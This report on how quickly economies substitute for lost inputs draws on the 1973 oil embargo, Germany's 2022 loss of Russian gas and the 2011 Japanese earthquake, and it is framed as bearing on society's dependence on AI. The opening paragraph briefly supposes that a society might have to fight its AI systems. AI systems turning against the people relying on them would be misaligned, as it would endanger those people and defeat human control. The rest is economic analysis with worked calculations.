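# Short-run and long-run substitution: the 2022 European gas cutoff and what it implies for dependence on AI

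## How substitution works and why it takes time

When an economy loses an input such as natural gas, crude oil or a computing service, the damage depends on how easily firms and households can use something else instead. Economists call this substitution, and it usually gets easier with time. A factory that can burn only gas this week may be able to burn oil next year. Germany lost such an input in 2022, when Russia, which had supplied about 55 per cent of its gas, cut deliveries through the main pipeline to zero between June and the end of August (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, *The Power of Substitution*, 2023). A society that hands much of its work to AI systems could lose them, or have to fight them, with far less notice. If adaptation takes time, a society that could live without an input next year may still not be safe from losing it tomorrow.

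How exposed an economy is to a cutoff depends on how hard it is to find substitutes in the first days and weeks, and on whether the economy has stocks to draw on while people adjust.

### The elasticity of substitution

The usual measure of how readily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose a firm uses gas and other inputs, such as labour, machines and other fuels. If gas becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the other inputs and the firm keeps its output constant, σ is the percentage by which it lowers its ratio of gas to other inputs. At σ = 0, the ratio stays the same whatever gas costs. At σ = 1, which Moll and colleagues consider unrealistically high for gas, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price lowers the ratio by 1 per cent. At σ = 0.05, a doubling of the relative price lowers it by only about 3.4 per cent.

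σ differs from the price elasticity of demand, though people often confuse them. The price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. The two are related, since a firm that can easily switch away from gas will buy less of it when the price goes up. But a glassworks that shuts down because gas is too expensive also buys less gas, and its closure counts in full towards the price elasticity even though the firm has substituted nothing. A 20 per cent fall in a country's gas use could therefore mean that firms switched easily or that a fifth of its factories are idle, and we need output figures to tell which.

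A buffer, by contrast, is a stock or spare capacity that covers a shortfall for a limited time while everybody carries on as before. German gas storage is a large one. Moll and colleagues put its capacity at roughly 240 terawatt-hours and 2021 consumption at about 905, so full storage would cover about fourteen weeks of average use. It would last less time in winter, when demand is about three times what it is in summer. The difference between a country with σ = 0 and one with σ = 1 may not be visible from outside until the storage runs out.

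### A formula for the damage

To turn σ into an estimate of lost output, economists often use the CES production function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution: σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Set normal output to 1, let g be the fraction of the input that remains after the shock, and let α be the input share, meaning spending on that input as a fraction of total spending before the shock. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output is

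Y = (α g^((σ-1)/σ) + 1 - α)^(σ/(σ-1))

The expression is undefined at σ = 0 and σ = 1, but it has a limit at both. As σ approaches 0, output approaches g, so losing 20 per cent of the input loses 20 per cent of output. This is called Leontief, or fixed-proportions, production. As σ approaches 1, output approaches g raised to the power α, which is the Cobb-Douglas form.

Moll and colleagues calculate the effect of a 20 per cent cut in gas with α = 1 per cent, roughly the share of gas in German spending. They have a stake in the result, since two of the three co-wrote a March 2022 forecast that a cutoff would reduce output by 1 to 3 per cent, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Output falls by 20 per cent at σ = 0, by 2.7 per cent at σ = 0.05 and by 0.2 per cent at σ = 1. If α is 2 per cent, the loss at σ = 0.05 rises to 4.5 per cent (a log change, equivalent to an ordinary fall of 4.4 per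 cent). The table adds three values of σ that they do not discuss, calculated from the same formula.

| σ | Output lost if α = 1% | Output lost if α = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.02 | 12.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Under Leontief production, losing a fifth of the gas idles a fifth of the country's workers and machines, even though gas was only 1 per cent of spending. Raising σ even slightly above zero greatly reduces the loss, because those idle resources can then be used to save gas. They can often save enough even if they do it inefficiently, since there are 99 euros of other inputs for every euro of gas. Substitution is harder with α at 2 per cent, because there is more gas to replace and less of everything else to replace it with.

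Substitution is still very limited at an elasticity of σ = 0.05. Once a fifth of the gas is gone, one more unit would be worth about fifty times what it was worth before. The total loss is small only because the country spent so little on gas to begin with.

Moll and colleagues conclude that losses are far smaller when the elasticity of substitution is very low than when it is zero. In the middle rows of the table, however, an economy with σ = 0.01 still loses 16 per cent of its output, and most of the improvement comes between 0.02 and 0.05. That range is so narrow that arguing over whether substitution is "possible" cannot settle which side of it a country is on. (This is an inference from their formula, and they do not make the point themselves.) Where σ falls matters more because the same economy can have a σ near 0.01 in the first week and well above 0.05 a year later.

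The formula also has only two inputs and leaves out supply chains, foreign trade and unemployment caused by falling demand. It assumes the same σ for small and large cuts, which becomes less plausible as the cut grows.

### The Le Chatelier principle

Economists call the idea that responses grow with time the Le Chatelier principle, after Henri Le Chatelier's principle in chemistry about how a physical system in equilibrium reacts to a disturbance. The economist Paul Samuelson applied it to firms and consumers in 1947. In *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, Samuelson (1960) called the original "vague and often teleological" and restated it as a theorem about maximisation. He applied the theorem to rationing, among other things. A household with a fixed coal ration cannot switch from gas to coal when gas becomes more expensive, so its demand for gas responds less to the price than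 it would without the ration. A constraint on one good makes demand for another less elastic, and in the short run nearly everything a firm owns is a constraint of this kind.

In this example with invented numbers, a glassworks makes 100 tonnes a week in a furnace that burns 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of gas per tonne. Glass sells for €200 a tonne, and costs other than gas come to €100. The firm could buy a furnace that needs only 0.7 MWh per tonne. It would add €18 to the cost of each tonne over its life and take nine months to order and build. With gas at €30 per MWh, the new furnace would save only €9 a tonne in gas, so the firm keeps the old one.

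Now the price of gas triples to €90. For nine months the firm has only the old furnace. It still earns €10 on each tonne, so it keeps running at full capacity and buys as much gas as before, which means its short-run response is zero. But the new furnace would now save €27 per tonne and cost €18 per tonne, so the firm orders one, and after nine months its gas use drops by 30 per cent.

Suppose instead that the price stays at €30 and the government takes away 20 per cent of the firm's gas. In the first week output also falls by 20 per cent, to 80 tonnes, which is the full Leontief loss. Nine months later the new furnace makes 100 tonnes with 70 MWh of gas, less than the 80 MWh the firm can still get. If an engineer and an economist had disagreed on the first day about whether the plant could save gas, both would have been right, because the answer depends on how long the firm has to adjust.

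When gas becomes more expensive, the firm in the example uses less of it. Using less gas changes which other equipment is worth having, and changing that equipment feeds back to lower gas use again. This happens whether the equipment replaces gas (a substitute) or works alongside it (a complement). The firm gets more of the equipment if it is a substitute and gets rid of some if it is a complement, and in both cases it needs less gas.

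Samuelson's version compared slopes at a point of equilibrium, so it covers small price changes. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended it to large ones, assuming that in the short run a firm could adjust some things for free and others not at all. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2025) gives the most general version so far. It lets everything be adjustable at a cost and assumes only that a bigger change never costs less than a smaller one in the same direction. Under some further conditions on how the choices interact, the long-run response is at least as large as the short-run one.

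The principle can fail, though, and some of the failures matter for sudden losses.

If two inputs are substitutes over part of a large price change and complements over the rest, the feedback between them can change direction and offset some of the initial response, making the long-run response smaller than the short-run one.

Another counterexample comes from lumpy choices. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, the preprint of the same paper, give it in a footnote, and it can be put in terms of generators. A firm with none decides it wants two, and its loss is the square of the difference between the number it has and two. This month the supplier won't sell fewer than three. Buying none leaves a loss of 4 and buying three a loss of 1, so the firm buys three. When it can later adjust freely, it goes down to two, so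 its short-run response is larger than its long-run response.

The result is also of little use for shocks that people expect to pass. Dekel and colleagues' theorem that a firm adjusts further at each later date assumes a single, lasting change. If the glassworks expects cheap gas again by spring, it may never order the furnace, and it will be no better prepared if cheap gas does not return.

Two more exceptions follow from what the models leave out (again an inference). First, some measures save more in the short run because they can't be sustained. A hospital can put off routine operations for two weeks and an office can go unheated for a few days, but neither can do so for a year. Second, a firm may go bankrupt before it can make slower changes, such as a glassworks that fails in the second month when it could not have installed a new furnace until the ninth.

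Even where the principle holds, it compares a smaller response with a larger one but doesn't specify how many weeks lie between them. Dekel and colleagues' condition on costs determines the direction of adjustment. The speed, which they call "an important but distinct question", depends on how costs rise with the size of the change. They also show that a series of decision-makers who each consider only their own term will move in the same direction as one who plans ahead, but possibly more slowly.

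### Machines that keep their appetite

Energy use is slow to adjust because so much of it is built into equipment. Economists call such equipment putty-clay capital. Before a firm builds a machine, the design is like putty, and the firm can choose a model that uses more or less energy. Once built, the machine is like hardened clay. It needs a set amount of energy per hour for the rest of its working life, and the owner can only run it or switch it off.

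As a rough illustration, suppose machines last twenty years, owners replace a twentieth of them each year, and after a price rise every new machine uses 30 per cent less energy than the one it replaces. At full production, energy use falls by about 0.03 per cent after one week, 1.5 per cent after one year, 15 per cent after ten years and 30 per cent after twenty. Owners can speed this up by scrapping old machines early, fitting new parts, or running the more efficient machines for more hours, so the calculation overstates the delay. But the reduction after twenty years is about a thousand times the reduction after one week, so even much faster adjustment would leave a large gap between the two.

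Kehoe and Atkeson (1997), in *Models of Energy Use*, used putty-clay capital to explain why energy use within a country barely changes from year to year when prices change, even though countries where energy is expensive use much less of it. A year is too short to replace many machines, but countries with lasting price differences have had decades to do so.

A rival "putty-putty" model also accounts for them. In it, a firm can rework its capital at any time, at a cost, but capital and energy are strong complements in both the short run and the long run. The two models predict very different effects from a lasting shock. A tax that doubles the price of energy lowers long-run output by 33 per cent in the putty-putty model and by 5.3 per cent in the putty-clay one.

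Energy use can therefore adjust equally slowly from one year to the next in two models whose estimates of the eventual damage differ by a factor of six. A country's struggles in the first months of a shortage are poor evidence about whether it will recover, and a good record over decades is poor evidence about how it will cope in the first month.

In *The Putty-Clay Perspective on the Capital-Energy Complementarity Debate*, Struckmeyer (1987) found that capital and energy are complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run, as putty-clay capital implies. But when he tested the putty-clay model against a standard model that ignores this distinction, the data rejected both. Each model lacked something about the path of adjustment, which we would need to know to say how bad the first weeks of a cutoff are.

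### From one process to a whole economy

In the German debate, managers said their plants could not run on less gas, and economists replied that the country as a whole could use less. Moll and colleagues argue that the managers were largely right about their own processes but wrong to generalise to the economy. They call this mistake a "micro-to-macro fallacy". An economy's elasticity of substitution is larger than that of its individual processes because the economy can also change which processes it runs.

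Imagine an economy that uses 100 units of gas to make 100 units of output, where no plant can replace gas with other inputs (σ = 0). Gas-intensive plants use 80 units of gas to make 10 units of output, and the other plants use 20 to make 90. Then the gas supply falls by a fifth. If every plant takes the same percentage cut, output falls by 20 per cent. If the gas goes first to the plants that produce the most with it, the gas-intensive plants get 60 units instead of 80, their output falls from 10 to 7.5, and total output falls by 2.5 per cent, even though every plant still needs as much gas per unit of output as before.

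Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms with an elasticity of zero can add up to an economy with an elasticity of one. His result requires the firms' input needs to follow a Pareto distribution (a few extreme cases and many moderate ones), so it proves that the gap between firm and economy can be wide but doesn't show how wide it is in any particular economy. Posada Posada (2025), in *Differences and Connections Between Individual (Leontief Type) Activities and Aggregate (Cobb-Douglas Type) Results*, finds something similar for capital and labour, and adds that the productivity term in the economy-wide formula then depends mainly on the technical features of the individual establishments. On that reading, an economy's σ depends partly on which plants exist, and plants take years to build.

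The calculation for the two groups of plants assumes that gas can move from the gas-intensive plants to the others, through prices or by order, and that the others can manage without a quarter of what the gas-intensive plants used to make. A shortage of glass may lead to a shortage of bottles, and then of medicines. If σ = 0 at every link of the chain, the loss for the whole economy is again 20 per cent. Moll and colleagues reply that firms can break the chain by importing the gas-intensive product, such as ammonia, instead of the gas. This is a strong reply for a country with ports and willing sellers, as long as there is time to find the sellers and ship the goods.

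These ways of coping take different amounts of time. A grid operator can cut off some users within hours. A firm with an existing foreign supplier might switch orders within weeks, whereas a new furnace takes most of a year in the example above, and a new plant takes longer. Houthakker's result compares one settled arrangement with another, without specifying how long the move between them takes. The economy-wide σ on the first morning includes only the switches that people can make by then, so it could be close to what the managers describe. Moll and colleagues agree that substitution takes time. They say that switching a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight is probably impossible, but they also report that a German firm did it when given longer.

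### What a stock is worth

In a final example with invented elasticities, a country loses 20 per cent of an input with a 1 per cent share. σ is 0.01 for the first three months, 0.02 for the next three and 0.05 from then on. According to the table, the country's output is 16.2 per cent lower in the first period, 12.1 per cent lower in the second and 2.7 per cent lower after that. The loss averages about 8.4 per cent over the first year. In the second year it is 2.7 per cent, and anyone who judged the country by that year alone would call it resilient.

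If the economy has a store that can cover the whole shortfall for six months, output does not fall during that time. It is 2.7 per cent lower for the rest of the year, which makes the average loss for the year about 1.4 per cent. The store removes more than four-fifths of the first-year loss, yet it needs to hold only a tenth of a year's normal use, well under half of what German gas storage can hold. An input that people use up as it is produced, such as a phone call, cannot be stored in this way.

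This assumes that firms use the six months to adapt. They have to order the furnaces and sign the import contracts while stored gas still meets their needs and production is still normal. If they wait because the tanks are full, σ will still be 0.01 when the gas runs out, and the 16 per cent loss will come in month seven.

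## The 1973–74 oil embargo

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On 17 October the Arab members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) announced an embargo on oil exports to countries they saw as supporting Israel, and then cut production. In November they produced 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a loss of 7.5 per cent of world output, and Iran and other producers made up only a small part of it. The economist Lutz Kilian considers the 7.5 per cent figure too high, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had produced unusually large amounts in September and would have cut back somewhat anyway. The Persian Gulf countries doubled the price of oil on 1 January 1974, and over the whole episode the price nearly quadrupled, according to *Beyond Hormuz* (2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper on preparing for energy shocks.

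The embargo itself did little harm to its main targets, the United States and the Netherlands. Traders rerouted oil so effectively that the embargo amounted to a "token gesture", according to *Forty Years Later*, a retrospective from the research institute Resources for the Future. The damage came from the price rise, which hit every country that bought oil.

The world had replaced a larger loss of oil before. The Suez crisis removed 10.1 per cent of world production in November 1956, but output was back to its October level by February, partly because producers outside the Middle East could pump more. By 1973 the United States had little spare capacity left. Its output had peaked in 1970, and in 1972 Texas dropped its limits on how much oil wells could produce.

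### What changed in weeks, quarters and years

In the first weeks people queued and went without. According to GEO ExPro, a trade magazine for petroleum geologists, some American petrol stations sold no more than 10 gallons per customer, and shoppers in Japan stormed the shops for toilet paper. The economists Frech and Lee later estimated that time spent queueing added 12 per cent to the cost of petrol for city dwellers in December 1973 and 50 per cent in March 1974. Several European governments banned Sunday driving, as some had done within weeks during the Suez crisis, and the United States introduced a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. These measures saved oil by making people drive less or more slowly, without giving them a substitute for petrol.

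The queues made oil look harder to replace than it was, because US policy made them worse. The government had introduced price controls in 1971. By June 1973, four months before the embargo, more than 1,000 filling stations had closed for lack of petrol. The energy economist William Hogan, in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy*, blames the shortages on federal rules that allocated fuel to local markets and didn't adjust when demand shifted.

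Fear of a shortage also raised demand. According to Resources, industrial countries built up their oil stocks during the crisis, which helped push up the price. The Le Chatelier principle does not account for this effect. The stockpiling suggests that people may try to buy more of a scarce good in the first days of a shortage than they did before, so their initial response can make the shortage worse than if they had not responded.

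Over the following quarters, people bought fewer cars. Moll and colleagues cite work by the economist James Hamilton, who found this after five historical oil shocks and concluded that it accounted for a large share of the fall in GDP over the next five quarters. Households that put off buying a new car protect their budgets, but car workers lose their jobs. Those households also keep driving their old cars, which may have delayed the switch to more efficient models (another inference).

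People had to replace their equipment to use less oil without driving less, and that took time. *Slowing the Growth of Energy Consumption*, a chapter of a US National Academies study from the late 1970s, puts the life of an American car at 10 to 15 years. It treats driving less and turning down thermostats as secondary to replacing cars, furnaces and buildings. The study also favours fuel economy standards, because buyers pay more attention to a car's price than to its running costs.

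Governments also made changes, though these were too slow to help in the winter of 1973. France launched the Messmer Plan, a programme of nuclear power stations to generate electricity without oil. Britain and Norway sped up drilling in the North Sea. The United States created a strategic oil reserve, and the oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinated a release of reserves during the 2026 Hormuz closure.

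On 7 November 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was supposed to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by the end of the decade. Hogan reports that the government's own analysts soon concluded that an aggressive programme starting in 1975 might at best eliminate oil imports for a short time around 1985. Eric Zausner, who supervised the analysis, recalled that his task came down to "redefining 'independence' and redefining '1980'".

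World oil consumption fell significantly in the early 1980s. The fall can't be attributed to the 1973 shock alone, because the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the Iran-Iraq War had raised prices further by then. Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 to support the price. It then abandoned the effort, and the price fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to $12 in 1986.

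### The price elasticity of oil demand

If world oil use fell by the full 7.5 per cent while the price quadrupled, the short-run price elasticity of demand was about -0.06 over those few months. This is a rough estimate inferred from the 1973 figures. Stocks and extra output elsewhere would have made the actual fall in use smaller, while the recession reduced demand for reasons other than price.

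Consumers also faced a smaller price rise than refineries, because the price of petrol includes refining, transport and tax. According to *Slowing the Growth of Energy Consumption*, prices of primary energy such as crude oil rose by 100 per cent on average between 1970 and 1978, but consumer energy prices rose by only 30 per cent. If the same relationship held for oil in 1973, the elasticity measured against consumer prices would be about -0.15.

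Long-run estimates are much larger. Hogan describes a comparison of rich countries in 1973, which plotted petrol use per unit of GDP against the price of petrol. Prices had been fairly stable for years, so drivers and carmakers had had time to adjust to them. The implied elasticity was close to -1, and many later studies with more data found something similar. Part of the gap between countries has other causes, however. European towns are more compact than American ones and the distances between them are shorter, so Europeans would drive less even at American prices. (Expensive petrol may have helped to keep the towns compact, but that would be an adjustment over generations.)

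We can't determine the long-run elasticity from the first years of data after a shock. The National Academies study found that the American response to the 1973–74 price rise was consistent with either a small long-run elasticity and fast adjustment or a large one and slow adjustment.

Suppose the price of oil doubles in two countries. In the fast country, the long-run elasticity is -0.2 and people make half of the remaining adjustment each year. In the slow country, the elasticity is -0.8 and they make an eighth of it each year. After one year, oil use has fallen by about 7 per cent in both, but after ten years it has fallen by 13 per cent in the fast country and 34 per cent in the slow one. The study's two versions gave forecasts of energy use in 2010 that could differ by almost a factor of two.

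### Innovation as a slow form of substitution

In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found that aggregate US data imply a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy on one side and capital and labour on the other. A 2019 draft of the paper describes this elasticity as "near Leontief".

World spending on oil more than quadrupled as a share of GDP in the 1970s, which suggests that σ was low. If σ were 1, buyers would cut their energy use in proportion to the price rise, and spending on energy would stay the same fraction of income. If σ is close to 0, they use nearly as much energy as before, and the fraction rises almost as fast as the price.

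In the long run, firms can also change what kind of technology they develop. Expensive energy makes it more profitable to develop engines that burn less fuel, so firms shift engineers to that work from saving labour. Economists call this directed technical change. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology began to advance rapidly when the oil shocks hit, and that this response makes energy significantly substitutable in the long run. A follow-up paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), uses a model of the world economy and finds that substitution that is weak at first and stronger later can produce very volatile prices in the short run and fairly stable spending shares in the long run. An economy with σ = 1 would also have stable shares.

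An economy can therefore look almost Leontief over one year and almost Cobb-Douglas over several decades. In 1973, for example, engineers had yet to design the more efficient car engines that drivers could buy later.

These estimates have two problems (both are inferences). An estimate from aggregate data may count other changes, such as a shift in spending from steel to services, as energy-saving technology. And "near Leontief" could mean a σ of 0.02 or 0.05, which give very different losses in the previous section's table.

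### Hogan and Manne's elephant and rabbit

Economists' argument about Russian gas in 2022 goes back to the energy debates of the 1970s. Many forecasters then assumed that the economy could not grow unless energy use grew with it. Hogan and Alan Manne examined this assumption in a chapter of *Modeling Energy-Economy Interactions* (1977) subtitled "The Fable of the Elephant and the Rabbit". A stew made from one elephant and one rabbit tastes mostly of elephant. Energy is the rabbit. It accounts for a small part of the economy, so one might expect losing some of it to make little difference.

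Hogan and Manne showed that this depends on σ. The next table uses the CES formula to illustrate the point for an economy that spends 5 per cent of its income on energy and has to halve its energy use. The 5 per cent share is a round number chosen for the example, and the results are this report's calculations, not Hogan and Manne's.

| σ | Output lost if energy use halves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
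| 0.1 | 30.5% |
| 0.2 | 13.1% |
| 0.3 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 3.4% |

The fable's claim that energy is too small a part of the economy to matter much holds in the lower half of the table, where energy is easier to replace. Near the top, where it is harder to replace, cutting energy use does serious damage to the economy. The National Academies study also concluded that when energy use has to fall a lot, the choice of elasticity determines whether the reduction in economic growth is "negligible" or "profound."

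The 1977 volume was about a transition away from oil and natural gas, and the National Academies projections ran to 2010. People would have decades to replace equipment, so a long-run σ was reasonable. In 2022 the question was what would happen within a year. The same formula applies, but a long-run σ would make a sudden cutoff look nearly harmless. Hogan describes energy scarcity as a lesser problem "over a reasonable period of time", but says interruptions of the oil supply remain a problem because there is little room to adjust in the short run.

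### How much of the recession oil caused

A US recession began in November 1973, and US GDP fell by 2.5 per cent after the oil shock. Economists disagree about whether oil caused all of this, so the fall in GDP is not a reliable estimate of how costly a sudden loss of supply is.

Hamilton (2011), in *Oil shocks and economic recessions*, found that since the Second World War, a rise in oil prices had preceded every US recession but one, and a recession had followed every disruption of the oil market but one. Oil very likely played some part in these recessions.

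The timing is less regular than this suggests. Barsky and Kilian (2004) list the recessions after 1972 beside the oil events that people associate with them. The 1990 recession began in July, a month before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The 2001 recession began two years after the OPEC meeting that supposedly led to it. The 1973 recession began a month after the start of the war, but two months before the Gulf countries doubled the price of oil.

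Barsky and Kilian argued in 2001 that economic conditions had already justified a higher oil price. The dollar had lost value after the United States stopped converting foreign central banks' dollars into gold, and interest rates had been below inflation since August 1972. Between August 1971 and August 1973, US producer prices rose by 42 per cent for lumber and 96 per cent for food and animal feed, but only 10 per cent for crude oil. Arab producers had also discussed an embargo before the October 1973 war, and they lifted it without achieving their stated political aims.

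Hamilton agrees that these conditions mattered but thinks the war explains when and how the producers cut supply. Arab and non-Arab producers faced the same oil market, yet Iran increased its output while the Arab countries reduced theirs. The most militant Arab states led the embargo, including some that had no oil to sell. This evidence convincingly links the cuts to the war, but it doesn't show how much of the recession they caused. Moll and colleagues add that many oil shocks coincided with large changes in monetary policy, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

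The CES formula leads to the same difficulty, though this is an inference. With an oil share of 1.5 per cent and a 7.5 per cent loss of oil, output falls by 0.3 per cent at σ = 0.05, 1.0 per cent at σ = 0.02 and 3.5 per cent at σ = 0.01. To explain the whole 2.5 per cent fall in US GDP, σ would have to be between 0.01 and 0.02. If σ was higher, most of the damage came from things the formula leaves out, such as lost car sales, or from causes other than oil. The size of the recession doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence about how hard oil was to replace.

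### Why the 2022 gas cutoff cost less

Moll and colleagues argue that Germany's loss of Russian gas seems to have done less damage than the oil shocks of the 1970s partly because the oil shocks were bigger. World spending on oil rose from about 1.5 per cent of GDP to 7 per cent in the 1970s, while spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent in the 2022 crisis. Oil prices also stayed high for longer.

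In normal times the world spends about 2 per cent of GDP on oil and 1 per cent on gas, so Moll and colleagues expect an oil shock to cost almost twice as much as a gas shock of the same size. That ratio may be too high for 1973. Oil's share was 1.5 per cent before it rose in the 1970s. At that share, the formula gives a loss of 3.6 per cent for a 20 per cent cut at σ = 0.05, compared with 2.7 per cent for gas. This suggests that the difference in shares makes the loss from an oil shock about a third larger, rather than nearly twice as large.

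They also point out that manufacturing is a smaller part of the economy than it was in the 1970s. Even in Germany it accounts for only about a quarter of value added, so trouble in factories affects fewer people.

Their remaining explanation is that oil price rises reach households faster than gas price rises. Petrol prices follow the oil market closely, and drivers see them every time they fill up. Many households buy gas for heating on longer contracts, so a price rise reaches them later and may reduce their confidence and spending less. If so, the 1970s shocks did more of their damage through falling demand, as each cut in spending reduced someone else's income. Moll and colleagues say that leaving out this effect was probably the biggest gap in their 2022 forecast. However, long contracts also give households less reason to turn down the heating in a shortage, because they still pay last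 year's price.

The contrast is also weaker for Germany than for the United States, because Germany came through the first oil shock with much less damage. German GDP fell by 0.9 per cent in 1975, compared with the 2.5 per cent fall in the United States.

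## The 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and supply losses without warning

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded entire towns and led to the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power plant. Nearly 20,000 people died. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points between February and March and did not return to its trend until July, largely because damage to power stations left factories short of electricity.

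Manufacturers outside Japan that used Japanese parts lost them without warning, so nobody had stocked up. The shortage also ended before anyone was likely to have built a new factory for the missing parts. This makes the earthquake a cleaner test of short-run substitution than the oil embargo, which coincided with price controls and large changes in monetary policy.

### Japanese-owned factories in the United States

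*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, working paper 2015, journal version 2019) studied the US affiliates of Japanese companies. The earthquake did not damage the affiliates' factories, but inputs from Japan made up about 22 per cent of their costs, compared with 1 per cent for firms that did not belong to a multinational, so missing parts were the most likely reason for any fall in their output.

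The economists compared the affiliates with other multinationals in the United States, giving more weight to firms of similar size in similar industries. The comparison removes seasonal swings and changes in American demand, which would have affected both groups. Customs records showed what each firm imported. The census had no monthly output figures for individual firms, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico, assuming it sent a constant fraction of its output there.

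Before the earthquake, the average affiliate imported about $8 million of parts and materials a month, 70 per cent of it from Japan. Container ships take several weeks to cross the Pacific, so total US imports from Japan did not drop sharply until April, when they fell by 20 percentage points. The affiliates' imports of inputs were lowest in June, at about $4 million below normal, and did not return to trend until October. Their output, as measured by exports, was lowest in May, at 53 per cent below normal. Over the whole episode, output fell by roughly the same percentage as imports, as it would under Leontief production.

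Carmakers publish monthly production figures. The table shows how far output fell at the North American plants of Japanese carmakers such as Toyota and Honda, relative to other carmakers' plants. The percentages are Boehm and colleagues' monthly estimates divided by the Japanese carmakers' normal output of about 12,200 vehicles per plant.

| Month in 2011 | Shortfall in output |
|---|---|
| March | 29% |
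| April | 51% |
| May | 59% |
| June | 37% |
| July | 18% |
| August | 10% |
| September | 3% |

The July figure is uncertain, and adjusting for each plant's usual seasonal pattern gives 31 per cent. The May figure is close to the 53 per cent from the export data, which suggests exports were a reasonable stand-in for output.

Output seems to have recovered because the usual parts arrived again. The episode therefore shows how badly firms coped for about half a year without enough of those parts, but it can't show how long they would have needed to find others. (This is an inference. Boehm and colleagues were still investigating whether firms reorganised their supply chains afterwards.)

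### How little the factories could substitute

Boehm and colleagues also estimated σ, using data from the six months before and the six months after the earthquake. For the Japanese affiliates, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and machines.

Imported inputs made up 35 per cent of the affiliates' costs. Under the CES formula, if a firm with that share loses half of its imported inputs, its output falls by 22 per cent at σ = 1, by 37 per cent at σ = 0.2 and by 48 per cent at σ = 0.03. (These are this report's calculations, and they treat all imported inputs as a single input.) The affiliates lost about half their output in the worst month, which is about as much as the lowest of these elasticities implies.

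The estimate of 0.03 is fragile, however. Its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 0.67, and the estimate rises to 0.24 when larger firms get more weight. The interval for the 0.2 estimate is 0.02 to 0.43. The evidence that firms could not easily replace Japanese materials with others is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether more labour or machine time could have helped.

Much of the difficulty probably came from how specialised the parts were. The affiliates bought 86 per cent of their imported inputs from companies in their own corporate group, which presumably made many of them for the group's own products. Other multinationals that used Japanese inputs had a σ of about 0.6 between Japanese and other materials. Firms outside any multinational had a σ of about 0.4 even though they bought almost nothing from related companies, so common ownership can't be the whole explanation.

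The affiliates imported less from countries other than Japan, which suggests that other suppliers could not fill the gap. A part from Mexico was presumably of little use without the Japanese part that went with it. Employment at the affiliates did not change noticeably, and the Japanese carmakers said they would use the stoppages for training.

Rival carmakers did not noticeably raise their output either. Boehm and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity and the cost of adjusting it for such a short time. There is therefore little sign that production moved during those months to plants that still had the parts they needed.

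Inventories didn't help much. In 2007, the latest year with data, Japanese affiliates held a little over three weeks' supply of materials, and parts already at sea would have added to that. Yet car output was already well below normal in March 2011. Some plants may have slowed down early to make their parts last, or run out of one part while they had plenty of others, but we can't tell which from the data.

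Problems at the Japanese parent companies, other than the interrupted supply of parts, could also explain the fall in output. Nearly all the firms that relied heavily on Japanese inputs were Japanese-owned, and ownership predicted a fall in output better than reliance on the inputs did. However, imports and output matched closely, which suggests that the missing parts were the main cause.

### How losses spread from firm to firm

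In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the losses within Japan. They used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of all Japanese firms, and identified roughly 20,900 firms in the disaster area. They counted the supply-chain links between every other firm and that area, and used firms five or more links away as the comparison group. They excluded firms headquartered in the four worst-hit prefectures so that damage to local roads or railways would not distort the result.

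In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at direct customers of disaster-area firms than in the comparison group, and 3.1 points lower at direct suppliers. The losses also reached customers' customers (2.8 points) and suppliers' suppliers (2.1 points), and were still measurable four links away. Economists later argued about such cascading effects in the German gas debate.

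Power cuts could have produced a similar pattern, since eastern Japan was short of electricity into the summer. But western Japan runs on a different grid frequency and can import little power from the east, so its supply barely changed. Carvalho and colleagues found that losses spread along supply chains in western Japan too. Among firms with a single plant, the estimated loss for direct customers and suppliers fell to 2.3 points, so some of the original effect may have come from firms that owned damaged plants in the disaster area.

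These annual figures look mild next to the monthly ones from the United States, but a severe short-run loss can be averaged out over a year. A firm that loses half its sales for one month and then recovers loses only about 4 per cent of its sales for the year.

Over the full year, Carvalho and colleagues estimate a σ of about 1.2 between intermediate inputs, and of about 0.6 between those inputs and labour and capital. Both are much higher than the six-month estimates for the US affiliates, as the Le Chatelier principle would lead us to expect. The two studies don't test the principle directly, though, because they cover different firms and use different methods. The Japanese estimates also assume that every input is equally easy to replace, and they rest on an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1. We infer that they would be a poor guide to inputs with a σ near zero.

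An early version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues reported that firms with customers or suppliers in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships.

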